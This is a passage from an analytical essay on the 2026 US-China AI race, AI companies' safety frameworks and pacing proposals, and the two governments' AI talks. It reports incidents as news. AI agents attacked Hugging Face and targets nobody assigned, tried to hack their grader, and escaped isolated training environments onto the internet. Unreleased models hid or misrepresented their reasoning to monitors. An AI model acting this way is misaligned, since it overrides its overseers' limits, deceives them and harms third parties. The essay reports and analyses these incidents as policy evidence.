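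The two countries' scientists can agree more easily about misuse. In April 2026, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, signed a joint statement in London. It warned that groups with limited technical ability might gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, so the two sides can agree on this danger without either admitting that its own laboratories might be the problem. An agreement on misuse could build trust, but governments could keep to it while still racing to superintelligence.

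### What each side thinks the other believes

People in the United States and China can easily find out what has been said in the other country. Within two days of an American report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade, China's *Global Times* had relayed it, as a translation by Cowhig (2026) shows. But people who hear a warning may not believe that the speaker means it. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing has called some American warnings "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. When Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet scientists likewise concluded that he did not mean it.

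The suspicion is understandable, because the Americans who warn about AI often work for companies that are ahead and want to stay ahead. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI available to everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates Liu's explanation of why he keeps working on systems he expects to end his career. If he stopped, he wrote, other companies' models would end it anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu was writing about his job rather than extinction, but he reasons like the follower in Tan's model, who expects the same loss whether or not he takes part.

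Americans have their own untested assumptions about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He says many people who make it begin by admitting they are not experts on China.

The *Qiushi* article might make that argument less convincing. The journal is written mainly for Party members, so a warning there is harder to dismiss as propaganda for foreigners. But the article appeared three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so Washington could suspect it was meant to be noticed. Neither interpretation is evidence that American leaders now think their Chinese counterparts fear losing control of Chinese AI.

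### Whether a moratorium has become plausible

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI is rising and that a moratorium may therefore be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. Besides the polls and open letters, they cite government actions. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. Days later, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

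They are probably right that the idea of an AI catastrophe has moved from the fringe into mainstream politics. The *Qiushi* article, which appeared after their paper, supports this. But most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and some of the policies didn't last. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A trend that depends on who is president is a weak reason to expect a moratorium.

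The evidence also doesn't measure the quantity that matters in their model. C is about how bad a catastrophe would be, whereas the researcher surveys ask how likely one is, and the public polls ask about worry or policy. Both the likelihood and the cost matter. Take two equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. If it believes that racing carries a probability p of catastrophe, it prefers to pause as well only when

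p × (1 + C) is at least 0.39.

At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, C has to reach 1.6. If a leader thinks the risk is only 1% but expects the same gain in speed, C has to reach 38. A president who considers AI "almost completely good", or a government that is confident it can shut an AI down, could agree that losing control would be many times worse than losing the race and still choose to race.

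Their argument would be stronger if a leader had said publicly that his own country's AI might escape control and that avoiding this was worth giving up a lead. Neither Xi's speeches nor Trump's remarks in the second half of 2026 went that far. "Both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe," the political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News, but both have also stressed AI's value in global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

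## What AI companies have done about rivals and risk

Some heads of AI companies have gone further than either president. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow down, partly because of incidents at his own company. In November OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Both companies were still building more capable models and had written safety policies that made allowances in case rivals went ahead.

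### How rivals have affected safety work

Some of the most direct evidence that fear of a rival changed a company's conduct dates from January 2023. Weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and had created a faster route through its internal reviews. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that competition had led OpenAI to give testers only days to look for dangers in new models, when it had once given them months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be partly true, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the saved time came from efficiency and how much from skipped work.

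The companies' safety frameworks, which set out what they will do before they build or release a dangerous model, also address rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards even during development. But the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment.

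Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google's decision to adopt the framework's measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic made the biggest change, to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, with an exception if a rival went ahead without them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause alone in the policy's third version. It separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

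This is close to Tan's cancellation argument, which loses much of its force if each developer adds to the risk, as in Gan's model.

A conditional promise can be sincere, since being careful only if others are is a sensible policy in a trust game. But the least careful developer can then loosen everyone else's commitments. The companies also decide for themselves whether the condition has been met. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

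The clauses are better evidence of what companies fear than of what they have done. OpenAI tightened its controls when it faced a possible Critical model in August 2026, and its announcement didn't mention using the exception.

### From an open letter to a proposed limit

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) named Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

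A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Another 190 had signed by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about the statement. They were still a small minority of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. The estimate uses LinkedIn's staff counts, which presumably include many people who don't build AI, so the share of researchers may be higher. The same post describes SpaceX, which owns xAI, as conspicuously missing.

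The statement called only for the ability to slow down, so people who wanted to keep racing for now could also sign it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no worse could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if its own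 models had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He argues that nobody could have done much with extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have revealed little about how dangerous AI behaves. Today's models show such behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

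His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

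Anthropic committed only to the first step, admitting evaluators, which could make a slowdown easier to check but wouldn't slow anything by itself. Amodei also wrote that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress, and that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. So Anthropic said publicly that the industry was going too fast, but its plan for slowing down depended on its rivals slowing down too.

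Beijing Business Today (2026), in *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training*, reported that several of those rivals had publicly supported Amodei's call, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. This is about as close as the industry has come to shared recognition, because each of them could see that the others supported the call. But public agreement commits them to very little until someone proposes a specific limit on the pace of development. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman has taken OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and the company will probably find out soon how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

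In early September, Pachocki had similarly said that labs might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). In November, he proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the measure, though whether it is a good one is disputed.

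In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The story drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

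The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small fraction of thousands of employees. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But two dozen is a lot of sources for one story, and the companies' replies didn't contradict the main point. Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

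Six days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

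Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, since a limit that moves only when a lab proves its safeguards are good enough could still hold a lab back for years. But if each lab judged its own proof, there would be no limits in practice.

Altman and Brockman said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this a commitment that every leading lab should be willing to make. The commitment doesn't cover what they would do if a rival were about to build superintelligence carelessly, which is the case where the models' conclusions differ most on whether holding back makes sense. OpenAI could also keep the commitment and still race, as long as its leaders believed they were staying in control.

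OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the essay in which the company's leaders proposed a limit on the race, also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. It says that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

### What the companies have slowed

These are the main slowdowns that the two companies acknowledged or the press reported in 2026:

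| When | Company | What it slowed or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release (for two weeks), its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and much of the work on a model called Astra |
| September to October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its newest models, and their use of tools |
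| By late September | Anthropic | Non-essential training, and changes to some of its training environments |
| By November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for one recent model |

OpenAI's slowdowns are the best documented. The first began immediately after the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. This is a fairly good sign that the framework had some influence on the company, because OpenAI acted on a possibility it had not yet confirmed.

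OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned run and a significant part of the training and testing of Astra were still on hold. The company also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

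Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that the earlier security upgrades were not enough. On 20 September, an AI agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the network filters of its isolated environment and reached a public chatbot outside. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to Beijing Business Today. OpenAI abandoned that training run and, for the second time in three months, paused work on its newest models.

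By 23 October OpenAI was training its most advanced models again, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company had moved training into an offline environment and used its strongest models to look for ways out of it.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models had escaped onto the internet. It then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training it considered non-essential, Beijing Business Today reported. Anthropic also told Axios that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. It is hard to say how much these measures slowed the company, because "non-essential" could cover a lot of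 training or very little.

This is some of the best evidence for the second claim. OpenAI had seen its own AI do something dangerous, and it slowed down without waiting for an agreement. In Tan's model, a warning shot that only makes ruin look worse has no such effect. The difference is probably that OpenAI was more worried about what might happen in its next training run, which it could make safer by waiting, than about how bad a distant catastrophe would be.

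But OpenAI's two training pauses lasted six or seven weeks in total, while Amodei wants to gain a year or two. OpenAI paused because it had found a hole in its security, and resumed once it thought the hole was closed. It never said that its models were becoming too capable and that it would hold them at their current level until alignment research caught up. Capabilities also kept advancing. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies, and that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

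Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would slow the race for customers but might not slow the race for capability, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. It might not be much safer either. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Rivals would also find it harder to judge how far ahead a company was, so they might fear a gap that didn't exist.

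OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules are needed so that cautious labs aren't left behind. If the claim is accurate, it is direct testimony that fear of falling behind makes it harder to be careful. But a company that wanted its rivals to pause too would say the same thing, and OpenAI gave no figure for the cost.

### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

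Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing the United States' lead. That lead would be hard to keep if China didn't slow down too. If American companies were nine months ahead and cut their speed in half while Chinese companies continued at full speed, China would catch up after 18 months. In that time, American companies would have made what is normally nine months of progress, so they would have gained nine extra months for safety work.

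If they slow to a quarter of their normal speed, China catches up after 12 months, and they have again gained nine months. However sharply they slow down, the time they gain before China catches up can't exceed their lead. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants and still be ahead, they would need a lead longer than that, or China would have to slow down too.

China could slow down because it agreed to, or because it lacked chips and access to American models. (It might also slow down without either if its companies depend heavily on copying American advances, a possibility the calculation leaves out.) Anthropic has put most of its effort into restricting chips and access. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified for the company at a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic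 has also argued, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Around the end of July 2026, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train their own models on the outputs of another developer's models, and warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's. Willison reported this alongside the letter on pacing that Amodei signed at about the same time.

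These positions are consistent, and they follow Aschenbrenner's argument that a side with a healthy lead can use some of it to work on safety. But the measures that protect the lead may also give China more reason to race. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says that Amodei's essay, published in June, treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses export controls and supply chains to wall itself off from autocracies. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the criticism that Amodei ignores the security dilemma and makes an arms race more likely by stressing hostility towards China.

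The critic has a point, because the Chinese government could reasonably conclude from all of this that America wants to slow down only after making sure China can't catch up. But the September essay does at least include coordination with authoritarian governments. The criticism also doesn't show that removing chip controls would make China more cautious, since China might use the chips to go faster.

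The companies may also have helped create the fear they now have to overcome. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay opposing AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China winning. The article argues that the people telling this story benefit from it. The story could still be true, but their interest in it is a reason to want evidence about China from people with less to gain.

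### Profit, liability and regulation

A company might slow down, or call for others to, without being very afraid of a catastrophe.

Liability could explain much of what OpenAI did between July and October. Its models had broken into another company's systems, and if it had changed nothing and they had attacked again, it would have found that very hard to defend in court or to customers. Almost any company would stop and fix the problem. The pauses are therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear another incident like the one at Hugging Face than that they fear extinction. But the motive may not matter much for slowing a race. Having to pay for its own accidents affects a company a little like Tan's penalty, at least when an accident leaves someone able to sue.

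Profit gives AI companies reasons for both speed and caution. Employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock market listing in June, the month it released Claude Fable 5. A company selling shares has a reason to keep releasing better models. It also has a reason to sound responsible, since many businesses want an AI supplier they can trust. Amodei says he wants companies to compete on safety. OpenAI lost few immediate sales during its autumn pause because ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running.

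Some of the companies' behaviour is harder to explain by profit. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever those companies are based. When Anthropic went public, Amodei also repeated his warning about the speed of development, which could deter investors who want growth, though telling investors about a risk can protect a company from lawsuits later.

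Critics also suspect that calls for rules protect the companies already in front. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Whether the criticism is fair depends on the rule. A firm limit on capability would hurt the leaders most, because they would have to wait at the limit while others caught up. Expensive safety requirements would hurt newcomers more, because a large company can spare 150 engineers or host a team of evaluators much more easily than a start-up can. OpenAI's proposal contains both a limit and a demand for proof of safeguards, so its effect on competition would depend on which was stricter.

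The companies may also hope to avoid strict rules by proposing mild ones. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (April 2026) reported that critics saw an earlier set of OpenAI's policy ideas as cover for avoiding regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought those ideas were a real improvement on previous ones, but pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for industry-friendly AI policies. Brockman, who co-wrote the November proposal to limit superintelligence, has been the committee's biggest donor.

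But both companies have also asked for rules that would bind them. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every leading company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements and to change incentives so that labs can pace themselves together. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will need to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would probably not write this. But the governance document gave detailed proposals only for cybersecurity and promised those for pacing "soon", and the November essay still gave no number. If OpenAI backed a specific limit that its own next model would exceed, its motives would be much easier to judge.

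## What the United States and China have done about rivals and risk

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments for rules that would let AI companies slow down together. The American and Chinese governments can each make such rules for their own companies, but those companies would still worry about foreign rivals unless the two governments reached an agreement. The two governments discussed AI at all three of their summits in 2026. Meanwhile, the United States kept trying to hold China back, and it tightened its restrictions on chips three days before the third summit.

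### How wide the gap is

The United States is months ahead of China in released models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch measured the time between an American model reaching a new high on a combined index of benchmarks and a Chinese model matching it. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

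The real lead could be longer, because this estimate leaves out the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have not released. Outsiders can't tell whether Chinese companies have anything similar. Some Chinese progress may also depend on American progress. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. A company that trains its models on a rival's outputs can stay close behind the rival without being able to overtake it.

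The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Horinger doubled its capacity every year, it would need almost four years to reach the size Colossus 2 is now. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

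Epoch estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%, though its data covered only a small part of that capacity.

A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models, because ideas spread quickly and the final training run for a strong model uses only a fraction of a big company's computing power. But chips may matter more from now on. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a country with five times as many chips can run roughly five times as many of them. Chinese leaders would then have good reason to fear that their small gap in models was about to widen greatly.

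A seven-month lead also limits what American companies could do alone. By the arithmetic in the previous section, they could gain at most about seven months for safety work before China caught up, unless China slowed down too.

### How fear of losing the lead has shaped American policy

For years American policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department cut China off from most of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. The United States was afraid of losing its lead and tried to slow its rival down, a response that most models of AI races leave out.

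The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted to speed up as well. In November 2024 it recommended first that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, but it offered little evidence that China had such a programme. The original Manhattan Project was started for fear of a German bomb, but it did most of its work after Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb project.

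The US government has so far left the race to AGI to private companies. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But its purpose is to speed up science by giving researchers AI tools and the national laboratories' data and supercomputers.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, contains more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and help for companies that export American AI. It also calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for the government to test the most capable models for national security risks. The administration evidently kept supporting safety research despite its fear of China. But the plan probably affects safety more by discouraging rules that would have made companies more careful.

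The military has been blunter. In a strategy memo of January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This makes official policy of the fourth link in the chain from fear to catastrophe, where a rival accepts less safety in order to go faster. Hegseth was writing about military use of AI, not about building superintelligence, but the Pentagon is a big customer and can influence what companies build. Urgency doesn't always produce speed. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years and offset China's larger numbers, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

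American chip policy has been much less consistent than these documents suggest. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions, then allowed the sales again that summer. In December Trump agreed to let China buy the much better H200 if the US government got 25% of the revenue. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That is a reasonable commercial argument, but a president who really believed that the winner takes everything would be unlikely to let the other side buy better chips in return for a share of the revenue.

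By November 2026 US policy had become stricter again. According to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on the 16th, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. He also said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

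### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Chinese leaders also worry about falling behind. In July 2017, two months after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world's top Go player in China, the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China must recognise its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts.

Most of the Chinese government's stated goals, though, are about getting people to use AI. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with AI far weaker than superintelligence.

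Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and that Americans who act as if there were one could bring it about. He and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, because it encourages people to cut corners and see the other side as an enemy. Rendall and colleagues take a similar view.

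Some support for this comes from the Trump administration itself. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A government that expected a decisive race to end within two or three years would surely take every good chip it could get. Beijing seems to be preparing for a longer contest, in which it would be dangerous to depend on a rival's chips. (Its companies could also rent good chips abroad until the November restrictions, so they may have needed the H200 less.)

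Chinese companies have also been spending less than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year. But Chinese companies may have spent less only because they couldn't buy enough chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

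The best evidence that China is racing comes from statements by company leaders, such as DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, who has said that his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. His statement conflicts with jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not superintelligence. Zhipu also plans to build a "fully self-training" model, so it is hard to argue that nobody in China is trying to build AGI or something beyond it.

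Much of the disagreement about whether China is racing arises because some people mean the Chinese state and others mean Chinese companies. There's no public evidence that the Chinese state is running a crash programme to build superintelligence. A very large one would be difficult to hide, since outsiders can find big data centres in satellite photographs. The American government has no such programme either. In both countries, companies are pursuing AGI with their government's encouragement, and the American companies have far more chips. The argument that China isn't racing because the state isn't leading the effort therefore applies equally to the United States.

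Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the Chinese state, at least for now, but it could change course quickly because it has a lot of power to direct companies, chips and electricity towards a single project.

It is harder to say whether talk of a race is creating one. Chip policy comes closest to a test. In May 2024, a year and a half after the American restrictions began, China set up a national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about as large as its first two combined. It has since discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. This looks like the security dilemma, although China set up the first of these funds in 2014, so American pressure strengthened an effort that already existed. An effort to make chips is also not the same as a race to superintelligence, though it would make one easier to start.

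### The talks resume

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks made no meaningful progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. In November that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Direct official contact on AI safety then stopped until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

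Unofficial talks continued, including a series that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has run with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. At the 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants worked on a scheme for ranking AI risks and on what each side means by "loss of control", according to the center (CISS, 2025). This work is slow, but the two governments need shared definitions to agree on what to prevent.

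The official freeze ended when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to The Standard (2026), China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

Fear of hacking was probably one reason for the change. In April Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model because it could be used to hack other people's software. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned that somebody could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale, a danger that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

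According to Quartz (2026), by July Bessent was due to lead the American side, and China wanted the talks to be technical rather than political. The first session took place in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. China's state broadcaster reported that Bessent led it with He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade talks with Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariffs and investment.

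Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. A White House fact sheet published at the end of the visit announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both for the Chinese side but called the technology AI, not super intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that there were no major breakthroughs.

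The 1963 agreement that set up the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union had an annex specifying the cable route and equipment. Some people compared the new U.S.-China channel for AI incidents to that hotline, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

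A working channel between the two governments could still prevent a disaster. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the participants' advice depended on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI, so an early call from Beijing saying "this is ours, and we have lost control of it" might change that advice. But a government would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival within hours, and the Soviet government never admitted the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak.

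### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. The plan was to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A fuller version of the same story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

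Shared testing methods might do more for the second claim than anything else on the list. If both governments ran the same tests and saw the same signs of danger, each would know what the other had seen. Shared tests might also reduce uncertainty about where the danger begins. That kind of uncertainty greatly reduced cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

It is unclear whether the November session took place. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention a session, and neither does Reuters' report of what Bessent said when he came home. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the session.

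In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The account doesn't mention guardrails, although Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on some. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The same story said they had agreed to maintain their tariff truce, which Reuters described as still undecided, so it may also have overstated how firm the guardrails were.

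Bessent made the most specific commitment in a television interview on 20 November. He said that under the presidents' agreement, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions", and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second promise is narrower, since a drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first but might not break the second. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves a list of targets in the morning is in some sense involved in everything that happens that day.

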